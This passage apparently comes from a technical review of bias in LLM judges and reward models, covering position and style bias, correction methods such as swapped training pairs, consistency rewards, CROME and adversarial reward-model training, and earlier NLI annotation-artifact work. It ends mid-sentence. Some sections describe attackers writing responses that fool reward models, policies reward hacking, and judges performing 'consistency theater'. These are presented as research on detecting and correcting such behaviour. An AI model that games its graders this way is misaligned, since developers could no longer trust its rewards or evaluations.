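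Unlike a model that scores one response at a time, a judge that sees two responses together can favour whichever comes first, which researchers call position bias. Including or omitting a reference answer can also sway a judge, as can a remark in the prompt that most people prefer the second response. Like scoring models, judges can favour length, formatting and confident wording.

### Order bias has an exact symmetry

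A judge gives one log-odds in favour of response A when A is listed first and another when A is listed second. Half their sum is the content score, c, and half their difference is the position bonus, p. The log-odds are c + p when A comes first and c − p when it comes second, so swapping the order flips the verdict whenever p is larger than c in absolute value. In the table, A is the better response and c is 1.

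| Position bonus | Chance of choosing A when first | Chance of choosing A when second | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 0.68 |

A developer who trains on both orders, with A as the winner each time, minimises

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(c+p)+\log\sigma(c-p)\big]$$

For any c, this is lowest at p = 0. Training on swapped copies therefore stops changing p once the bias is gone, unlike training on counterfactual pairs with a fixed winner. Swapping also needs no rewriter, so it can't accidentally change the quality of a response. A developer can also recover c exactly without any training by running the judge in both orders and averaging the log-odds, but this takes twice as much compute.

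### JudgeLM's three augmentations

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4's judgements. They collected 105,000 questions, sampled pairs of answers from a pool written mostly by 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score both answers and explain the scores. One question asks how many albums a band that released two would have made if it had produced two more. The table shows how each augmentation changes this training item.

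| Augmentation | Reference in the prompt | First answer | Second answer | Target scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | "4" | "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" | 10 and 1 |
| Swap | None | "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" | "4" | 1 and 10 |
| Reference support | A worked answer ending in four albums | "4" | "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" | New scores from GPT-4, which has read the reference |
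| Reference drop | Present or absent at random | "4" | "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" | The scores that match the version used |

Reference support is meant for questions the judge lacks the knowledge to assess. Reference drop is meant to address a side effect that Zhu and colleagues call format bias, in which a judge trained only on prompts with references, or only on prompts without them, may do badly on the other kind. They tested each change on a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 items.

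| Training prompts | Reference at test time | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | No | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| Without references, plus swapped copies | No | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Without references | Yes | 73.1% | 67.8% |
| With references | Yes | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| With references | No | 75.7% | 73.4% |
| References dropped at random | No | 76.9% | 77.1% |
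| References dropped at random | Yes | 80.4% | 81.2% |

Training on swapped copies raised consistency by 5.4 points but agreement by only 0.6. It reduced position bias without removing it. Verdicts that favoured the first position outnumbered those that favoured the second by 13.1 percentage points before the change and by 9.6 afterwards. The loss is lowest when the position bonus is zero, but a short training run may not reach that point, and a judge that reaches it on the training pairs may still show a bonus on new ones.

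Format bias mostly affected the judge trained without references, which got worse when it was given one. The judge trained with references did about as well without them as a judge that had never seen any.

More data and larger models improved consistency at least as much as augmentation did. With 100,000 items and no augmentation, the 7-billion-parameter judge reached 82.6% consistency and the 33-billion-parameter judge 87.9%. Adding all three augmentations raised consistency to 83.6% for the smaller judge and 91.4% for the larger, but agreement with GPT-4 fell from 83.7% to 81.1% and from 90.1% to 89.0%, respectively. GPT-4, their teacher, gave the same verdict in both orders 85.8% of the time, less often than the larger judge.

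That consistency didn't carry over to a harder test, JudgeBiasBench, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced and He and colleagues used to test their scoring models. When the worse response moved to first place, 31.5% of JudgeLM-7B's correct verdicts became wrong. The judge was right on only 51.6% of these pairs in the original order. It distinguished the responses by content so weakly that even a small position bonus could decide the verdict.

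### Worse answers that look better

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, targeted judges that choose an attractive wrong answer over a plain right one. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a specified bias, but found it difficult to get answers that were hard enough to judge. Two other recipes worked better:

- **Off-topic answers.** GPT-4 writes an instruction that resembles the original but asks for something else. GPT-4 answers the new instruction, while the good answer to the original comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset. GPT-4's answer is richer in detail but misses the point.
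- **Erroneous answers.** GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes a convincing answer with a deliberate fault, such as an omission or a false fact. In one example, a fluent description of the kookaburra calls the bird native to Korea.

The researchers then discarded every pair that both a baseline judge and GPT-3.5 got right. They added the remaining 8,504 pairs to about 268,000 ordinary ones and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the combined set, with each pair in both orders. They trained a comparison judge the same way, but without the new pairs.

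On 80 handmade cases designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 85.0%. Across three other tests, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap rose from 79.5% to 89.0%, although the new pairs weren't aimed at order. This may be because a judge that is better at telling right answers from wrong ones has a larger c, so its verdict flips less often even if its position bonus p is unchanged. Removing the swapped copies lowered accuracy by up to five points but had little consistent effect on agreement between the two orders, which fell by 3.4 points on one test, rose by 3.2 on another and barely changed on the third.

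GPT-4 wrote 7,460 of the 8,504 rejected answers in the new pairs, while the chosen answers came from a variety of models, so a judge could learn the shortcut of marking down GPT-4's style. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the gain. They also warn that a set of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and recommend using the pairs only to supplement ordinary data.

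Their experiment with a scoring model gives some support to the warning. After training with the new pairs, the model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 82.4% on cases where the worse answer was longer, but fell from 91.7% to 58.3% on cases where the worse answer repeated a familiar fact. There were only 12 cases of the second kind, each counted in two orders.

### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

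Reinforcement learning lets a developer reward consistency directly. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges at Meta with GRPO on 22,000 synthetic pairs. The worse response in each pair either gave the wrong final answer to a maths problem or answered a garbled version of an ordinary request. The correct verdict was therefore known in advance, and the basic reward was 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. In the consistency version, the judge received a reward of 1 only if it was right with the two responses in both orders.

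They also trained a judge that reads one response at a time, reasons about it and gives it a score from 0 to 10. The reward was 1 if the judge's scores for two responses ranked them correctly. This judge can't have a position bias, but it can give both responses the same score. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter judges on 12,700 pairs with objectively correct labels.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict flips, or scores tie |
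|---|---|---|
| Reads pairs, before training | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Trained with the consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Reads one response, before training | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| Reads one response, trained | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Training on both orders was hardly better than training on one random order, probably because randomizing the order already keeps position from predicting the right answer. The consistency reward cut the share of verdicts that flipped when the order was swapped by about eight points, but it did not improve average accuracy in a single order, which went from 58.8% to 58.3%. Pairs that stopped flipping were about as likely to end up wrong in both orders as right in both.

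A judge that read one response at a time did better than a pairwise judge with any of the corrections. Its advantage was smaller with 70-billion-parameter models, where it was right in both orders 65.0% of the time, against 61.2% for a pairwise judge trained on both orders.

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) trains a judge for responses that contain images, and rewards its consistency separately from its correctness. The judge first writes down what it observes in the images and checks each response's claims against those notes. The researchers then swap the two responses, along with their names throughout the notes, and the judge redoes only the final evaluation and scores. It earns the consistency reward if it still prefers the same response. Before they added this reward, the judge picked the first response about twice as often as the second, and afterwards it picked each nearly equally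 often.

This check misses any order bias that enters while the judge writes its notes, since the notes carry over. A judge can also earn the consistency reward by being wrong both times. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out "consistency theater", in which the judge writes coherent notes that have little to do with the images.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind CausalRM) applies the idea to two ways of judging, scoring answers separately and comparing them as a pair. An 8-billion-parameter judge first learns from worked judgements, then from DPO pairs in which the rejected judgement is biased by order, length or formatting. Finally, GRPO rewards the judge when its separate scores agree with its pairwise verdict. The two methods agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the base model. Leaving out this consistency stage lowered agreement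 with human labels from 76.8% to 74.5%.

Rewarding judges for consistency may also generalise better than training them on consistent examples. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) first tried supervised training on such examples for judges that apply several rules at once. The examples took a lot of resources to generate, and the resulting judges did poorly on new scenarios. The paper then switched to GRPO, with a reward based on the base model's verdicts on each rule alone. This reward trains a judge to be consistent with those verdicts even when they are wrong.

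### How consistent are today's judges?

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 general-purpose judges in March and April 2026. They showed each pair of responses in both orders and measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50%. On MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons with expert labels, the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

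Order can change individual verdicts even when the gap is near zero, because flips towards the first response can cancel flips towards the second. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite counted the flips and found that swapping the responses changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

Position bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. On a set of article summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which the model's choice depended on the order. The model picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one.

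Smaller judges are more sensitive to the order of the responses. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four open judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters changed between 19 and 47 of 100 verdicts when the order changed. They changed none when the researchers repeated the same order, so asking the same question twice does not reveal this bias. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge on one instruction-following test changed by 46.2 points depending on the order of the responses. The researchers' own judge, trained with random orders, stayed stable.

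### Wording has no exact swap

Swapping the order of two responses doesn't change which one is better, so the correct label after a swap is certain. Lengthening a response or making it sound more confident can change its quality, so the correct label is less certain. The same is true of the rewritten pairs for scoring models.

Remarks that a developer adds to the prompt are more like order, because the developer controls how often they are true. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on exam questions with an invented majority opinion. The opinion was right half the time, so it carried no information. A right answer received a reward of 1, plus a bonus of γ₁ if the majority was wrong. The penalty was γ₁ for following a wrong majority and γ₂ for answering wrongly when the majority was right.

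Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy must then ignore the majority. This holds for questions the model can answer. When it cannot tell which of two options is right, always following the majority earns ½ − γ₁/2 on average, and always opposing it earns ½ + γ₁/2 − γ₂/2. These are equal only if γ₂ is twice γ₁. Otherwise, one of the two strategies earns more.

The table shows accuracy on 246 validation questions. The model had seen only the majority opinions in training.

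| Condition | Before training | Supervised training | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added remark | 66.2% | 75.4% | 80.8% |
| Majority backs the wrong answer | 63.3% | 72.4% | 68.7% |
| Expert backs the wrong answer | 60.5% | 60.2% | 74.0% |
| Right answer listed first | 92.3% | 73.6% | 87.8% |
| Right answer listed second | 41.0% | 73.6% | 63.0% |

GRPO transferred to the unseen expert claims, while supervised training on the same data did not. GRPO only halved the effect of order, from 51 points to 25, so learning to ignore one kind of cue didn't remove the effect of another. Supervised training left no gap between positions and did slightly better against false majorities. Some of GRPO's gains come from answering the questions better in general, as the first row shows.

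The best evidence on wording comes from Zhou and colleagues' training method. GPT-4o wrote extra rejected responses that contained subtle errors and displayed one of the biases, such as false authority or flattery, then checked that the original chosen response was still better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding it for correct verdicts. The test pairs had different origins, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did most of the rewriting, but they covered the same 12 biases as the training pairs.

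| Judge | Correct verdicts lost when the bias is added | Accuracy without added bias | Accuracy with added bias | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 45.8% |
| GRPO on ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| Supervised, with OffsetBias pairs | 20.5% | 74.8% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| GRPO with biased pairs | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the biased pairs halved the loss of correct verdicts compared with the same training on ordinary pairs, but it lowered the RM-Bench score by 2.5 points. The comparison with OffsetBias is less informative because both the data and the training method differ.

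In the last row, the judge is five points more accurate when the worse response shows the bias than when it doesn't. A judge that ignored the bias would be about equally accurate in both cases. The rewritten pairs may be easier, because Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which a stronger model agreed with the human label. But the judge has probably also learned to penalize confident or flattering wording, the same overcorrection that fixed-winner pairs can produce in scoring models.

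## Can training protect against biases nobody has named?

Most of the methods described so far correct only the biases that a developer has listed in advance, because the developer must suspect a feature before rewriting answers to add it or penalising its correlation with the score. InfoRM, CausalRM and the small bias-only models borrowed from work on language inference do not need such a list, but their training cannot distinguish a bias from a real sign of quality when both predict the label.

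Preference labels alone don't contain enough information to make that separation, so researchers have tried adding a language model's description of quality, a second judgment of individual responses, or a fixed list of criteria that the score is allowed to use.

### Describing quality instead of bias

CROME, from a team mostly at Google DeepMind, needs no list of spurious features. As *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* explains, a language model lists what makes an answer good, and the reward model then trains on pairs that differ in those qualities. Each preference pair goes through three steps:

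1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the prompt and both responses and names five attributes that matter for judging an answer to that prompt.
2. It rewrites the chosen response to make it worse on one attribute at a time, and the rejected response to make it better on one attribute at a time.
3. A language model checks that each rewrite changed the intended attribute substantially and left the others alone.

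Each rewrite is paired with its original. The original is preferred to a degraded version, and an upgraded version is preferred to the original. For a prompt requesting a table of two causes of global warming, Gemini named five attributes, which were accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The less accurate version of the chosen answer includes the claim that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", and the less complete version has an empty description column.

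These pairs have a fixed winner, but they push the reward model towards quality instead of away from a style. They also avoid a shortcut that arises when a language model rewrites only the rejected responses, because the reward model can then learn to reject any response with traces of that editing. Gemini writes the winner in an upgrade and the loser in a degradation, so traces of its editing don't predict the label if both kinds of pair are about equally common in the final data.

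CROME also makes ties by pairing two answers with a question that neither addresses. In one example, two answers about a Renaissance comedy accompany a question about computer cables. Some of these ties use Gemini's rewrites, so they also cover any style that changed by accident during rewriting. The training loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} \log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

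The first sum covers the original preference pairs and the quality pairs. The second is the usual tie loss, where m is the score gap between two tied answers. The developers set λ to 1.

Rewriting and pairing expand the dataset to about 21 times its original size, so the developers filter it with a reward model trained on the original data alone. They keep a new pair only if that model's predicted probability differs from the label by more than 0.2. For a quality pair, this means the model gives the better answer less than an 80% chance of winning. For a tie, it means the model gives one answer more than a 70% chance. This leaves about 3.5 times the original amount of data. The filter focuses training on the model's mistakes, but it also tends to keep faulty rewrites, because the model's prediction will often differ from a wrong label.

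The quality pairs should widen the score differences due to content, and the ties should shrink the bonus for style.

### How much CROME improves the reward model

The developers started from Gemma-2-9B and trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. They compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, the method of Liu, Xiong and colleagues that borrows responses from other prompts. They tested on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which repeats the RewardBench comparisons after edits that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, typos and added web addresses. The table shows results for models that score one response at a time.

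| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| reWordBench, average | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

CROME's lead of 2.0 points over RRM on RewardBench comes entirely from safety prompts. Averaged over the other three areas, CROME is about a point behind RRM. The paper's headline gain of 5.3 points is for a different design, which processes both responses together and also improved most on safety.

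CROME's lead on reWordBench mostly reflects better judgement overall, because it was already ahead before the edits. The edits reduced CROME's ranking accuracy by 18.8%, compared with 19.8% for the uncorrected model and 20.8% for RRM, so CROME is only slightly less sensitive to wording than the uncorrected model.

The best evidence that CROME reduces an unnamed bias concerns length. On 761 RewardBench pairs in which the right answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, the version that takes both responses as input scored 83.2%, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for ordinary training. However, the right answer to a harmful request is often a short refusal, so part of this gain may come from the same safety improvement.

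More data of the same kind doesn't explain CROME's results. When both models were given the two responses together, RRM with 50% more training data scored 82.5% on RewardBench, against 87.9% for CROME. CROME also doesn't simply copy Gemini's judgement, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% when the developers used it directly as a judge. Better preference data narrows the gap between CROME and RRM. With 20,000 pairs from a stronger dataset, CROME's lead on reWordBench was 1.9 points.

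Most of the improvement comes from the quality pairs. Without any ties, the version that reads both responses beat RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench and 9.2 on reWordBench. Adding the irrelevant-question ties raised the first gain to 5.4 but lowered the second to 8.1, so the ties improved general accuracy without making the model more resistant to edits. The developers say these ties teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. The model can therefore still favor bullet points in relevant answers, which is the same loophole that RRM's neutral pairs leave open.

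Another kind of tie did better on edits. The developers had a language model rewrite the worse answer, in its original style, to match the better one on the listed attributes. These ties produced a gain of 12.5 points on reWordBench but only 3.4 on RewardBench.

### How complete is the list of qualities?

CROME's causal model assumes that the true reward depends only on a set of quality attributes, and CROME uses five attributes listed by Gemini in place of that set. To test how much the list depends on which model writes it, the developers had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B each list five attributes for each of 50 prompts. On average, 3.7 of the five overlapped as judged by GPT-5.1, and 3.5 as judged by Gemini 3 Pro, so more than a quarter of each list was missing from the other. For a request to write a short article about learning JavaScript, only Gemma listed format and only Gemini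 listed relevance.

Agreement between the lists doesn't prove them right, either. In one prompt, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Both language models listed confidence among the five qualities. They may have meant an appropriate level of confidence, but a rewriter told to increase it could make the answer more assertive, and CROME would then train the reward model to prefer false certainty.

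Omitting a quality from the list does less harm. No rewrite deliberately changes that quality, so the reward model still learns it from the original preference pairs, although other qualities may gain weight relative to it. This could explain CROME's mixed results on RewardBench 2. It scored 63.6% overall, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for ordinary training, but it did worse than the ordinary model on maths (61.8% against 63.9%) and on following precise instructions (31.9% against 33.8%). In both areas an answer can fail on one exact detail, which broad attributes such as clarity and completeness may not capture.

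The developers also replaced Gemini's attributes with a fixed list of five features that are often spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench dropped well below CROME's. The choice of attributes therefore matters, but the comparison was with a deliberately bad list, so it doesn't show that Gemini's list is complete.

Some disagreements between the reward models and the benchmark are about values, and no list of writing qualities would settle them. For a request to help draft a legal notice to a neighbour, all three reward models scored a full draft with disclaimers above a refusal, while the benchmark labels the refusal as correct. That label is debatable, and whether it is right depends on when an assistant should decline.

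### Training an attacker to find mistakes

A developer can look for responses that the reward model scores wrongly without describing what makes a response good. This requires a separate assessment of the responses, because the reward model's score alone doesn't show whether it is wrong.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, researchers at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech used a second reward model. They trained a language model, the attacker, to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores poorly. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, the attacker's reward is

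$$\begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

T is the target's average score for an ordinary language model's responses to the prompt, and C is large enough that the second case is always worse. With λ = 2 and T = 0, a response that scores 1.5 with the target and −1 with the second model gets 3.5. A response that scores 1.5 with both gets −1.5, because both models score it highly.

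The researchers keep a response only if the difference $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary responses. They label each one as rejected and pair it with an ordinary response that the target scores above average. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

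The automatic labelling treats strong disagreement between reward models as a sign of a bad response. In a simulation where a separate reward model defined true quality, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses. This supports labelling the extreme cases and suggests that penalising mild disagreement would mostly add noise.

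The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Successful responses included text without punctuation and answers with random words in the middle. In tests, a policy could train against the corrected reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

These faults differ from the usual style biases, which the method is poorly suited to finding. In the simulation, the two reward models trained on the same data in different orders. If that data favours long answers, both models probably will too, so the attacker gets little reward for padding answers. A second reward model trained on different data helps only if that data doesn't have the same bias.

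### Steering a response towards the wrong score

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, take their second opinion from a policy. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to write preferred responses and steers it, one token at a time, towards responses that the reward model underrates. At each step it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the one that minimises

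$$r(\text{response so far}) - \alpha \log \pi(\text{token})$$

where r is the reward model's score and π the policy's probability. The second term keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens, so this is presumably a misprint.) The table shows three invented candidates with α = 0.5.

| Token | Score of the response so far | Policy's probability | Value to minimise |
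|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 60% | 1.46 |
| B | 0.4 | 20% | 1.20 |
| C | 0.3 | 1% | 2.60 |

C lowers the score slightly more than B, but the search picks B because C hardly fits the sentence. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, the researchers train another policy on the same data with the labels reversed, then steer it towards high scores.

They run this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, which earlier work found to be the most influential. They keep a variant only if the reward model misranks it, scoring a good variant below the original rejected response or a bad one above the original chosen response. They then start training again on the original data plus these pairs with the intended labels.

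Pathmanathan and Huang tested reward models based on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on two public datasets about helpfulness and safety. They had another language model edit the test responses by padding them, capitalising or misspelling harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. On average, these edits reduced accuracy less for REFORM than for RRM or ordinary training. REFORM's search didn't use a list of these edits, so this is a fair test of protection against unnamed weaknesses. It is a narrow test, though, because three of the four edits act on harmful words.

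The search was most useful for finding good responses that the reward model underrated. Random edits and a language model prompted with a list of attributes also found overrated bad responses, but they mostly failed to find underrated good ones.

REFORM's labels depend on two policies, which both learn from the same preference data as the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang added the variants to the training data without checking each one. If people in the preference data preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the first policy would learn to write confident wrong answers, and REFORM would label them as good.

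### Naming the bias automatically

He et al. search for a description of the bias instead of examples of it. They train a language model, the explainer, to write these descriptions. It first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of a reward model's preferences. DPO then trains it to favour descriptions that pass a test in which the researchers add and remove the behaviour. For one reward model, 48% of the explainer's descriptions passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

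A confirmed description may still refer to a real quality, such as answering the question directly. The researchers therefore treat it as a possible bias only if the reward model also disagrees with the human label on that pair. For RM-Mistral-7B, the six features that passed included some that rarely appear on lists of known biases, such as mentioning uses nobody asked about and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges.

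The researchers then made counterfactual pairs from these features. Only 775 of the 3,000 pairs for RM-Mistral-7B passed GPT-4o's check and a length limit. The table shows that model's RewardHackBench accuracy by category after fine-tuning either on these pairs mixed with ordinary ones or on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

| Category | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
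| Surface | 81.3% | 86.4% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning | 77.9% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Off-topic | 47.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| Style | 72.0% | 75.7% | 75.1% |

The targeted pairs did better than ordinary data on reasoning, sycophancy and off-topic answers. They did no better on style for any of the three reward models, and style seems closest to features such as padding and polished wording. The pairs may have taught the models to give more weight to substance without making them much less sensitive to the named features.

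The search can also miss biases that the annotators share, because it requires the reward model to disagree with the human label. If the annotators liked assertive answers too, the reward model would agree with them, and the researchers would discard the explanation.

### Restricting what the score can depend on

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues avoid the search by limiting what the reward model can learn. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replace the neural network's score with a weighted sum of explicit criteria:

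$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is a language model's grade for the response on criterion k, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Claude Opus 4.7 turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The experiments use the 89 that varied enough to matter or that the researchers wanted to adjust. The language model about to be trained ranked responses with the constitution as guidance, and the researchers fitted the weights to those rankings.

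Such a reward can still learn a bias, but only one that the grades can express, and a developer can see it in the weights. When the researchers fitted the weights to Gemma 3 12B's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. They could correct this by making the weight negative. With a neural reward model, they would have needed a separate test to discover the bias.

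To test the effect, the researchers used each set of weights to pick the best of several candidate responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned the language model on those picks. The trained models rated poems and maths solutions on a five-point scale after a user claimed to like or dislike them. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. It also reduced the gap on written arguments, which weren't in the training data. Some of the gap remained, partly because the graders sometimes gave a more sycophantic response a lower sycophancy score.

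That result still depends on a written criterion for sycophancy, although the criterion came from a general document and not from any suspicion about this reward model. The gender experiment comes closer to testing an unnamed bias. The researchers asked models to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, for people whose names and pronouns indicated their gender. They then corrupted the preference labels by flipping a growing share of those that went against the stereotype.

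As the researchers flipped more labels, policies trained with neural reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, for films as well as jobs. With the weighted criteria, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed. One criterion measures whether a response treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so no weight on it could reward stereotypes specifically. A version that prevented undesirable behaviours from getting positive weights gave similar results, so the protection in this test came from the criteria, not from the limits on their weights.

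The experiment's design favours the method, because the planted bias could not be expressed directly through the criteria. A preference for long answers would be harder to keep out, since length may correlate with grades for thoroughness or clarity. If the language model that grades answers gives a longer one a higher mark for accuracy because of its length, the bias enters through a criterion that looks legitimate, and inspecting the weights won't uncover it.

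Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly control behaviours missing from the criteria, and that a policy might exploit these behaviours as a proxy. In their experiments they only chose among existing responses, so the results don't show what would happen if reinforcement learning let a policy search for responses that exploit the graders' mistakes.

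## What did earlier work on natural language inference show about these methods?

Researchers tried bias-only models, adversarial removal and counterfactual data on natural language inference before anyone applied them to reward models. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The labels are much clearer than human preferences, so this work is a good test of what the methods can achieve.

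### Classifiers that never read the premise

The two standard datasets are SNLI, with about 550,000 sentence pairs, and MNLI, with about 425,000. To build them, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI, while always choosing the most common label scores about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently found a similar result in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their classifier did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets and reached 69.0% on SNLI.

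The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, neutral sentences by adding a purpose, and entailed sentences by dropping details. Length was a clue here too, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. Some habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed sentence. "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words that most strongly indicate entailment in SNLI.

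Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sets into Easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full models scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. They warned against deleting the easy examples from the training data. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue against contradiction. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) tested deletion with three bias-only models. The accuracy of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, fell on MNLI from 84.5% to between 51.7% and 65.5%.

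*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in data written by language models. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on such data did much better on other language models' data than on SNLI, so different models may produce similar clues. This is a reason to test a corrected reward model on human-written text as well as on a language model's rewrites.

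### HANS, the counterpart of RM-Bench Hard

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers were also using shortcuts that involve both sentences. They built a test, HANS, around three such shortcuts.

| Shortcut: predict entailment if... | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
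| the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| the hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

HANS contains 30,000 examples generated from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half, much like the Easy and Hard splits of RM-Bench. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and at least 95% on the half where the shortcuts work. On the other half, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three shortcuts. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of both halves. Training on MNLI does little to discourage the first shortcut, because 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it.

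When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT reached about 100% on HANS with no loss of accuracy on MNLI. They then withheld some templates from training to test generalization. Accuracy on one withheld type of misleading relative clause rose from 1% to 93%, but accuracy on valid inferences from a passive sentence to its active equivalent fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still contained passive sentences paired with hypotheses that didn't follow, and BERT probably learned that passive premises never entail anything. Reward models can overcorrect in the same way when trained on counterfactual pairs with a fixed winner.

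### What bias-only models achieved

Most later methods were meant to improve HANS scores without adding HANS-like examples to the training data. Clark and colleagues trained a bias-only model on features such as the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, then combined it with BERT in a product of experts. They also tried reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label.

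Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, argued that both approaches waste data, because the main model learns little from any example that the bias-only model can solve. Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but makes its target less certain. They first train an ordinary classifier, the teacher. If the teacher gives label j the probability $p_j$, and the bias-only model gives the correct label the probability β, the new target for label j is

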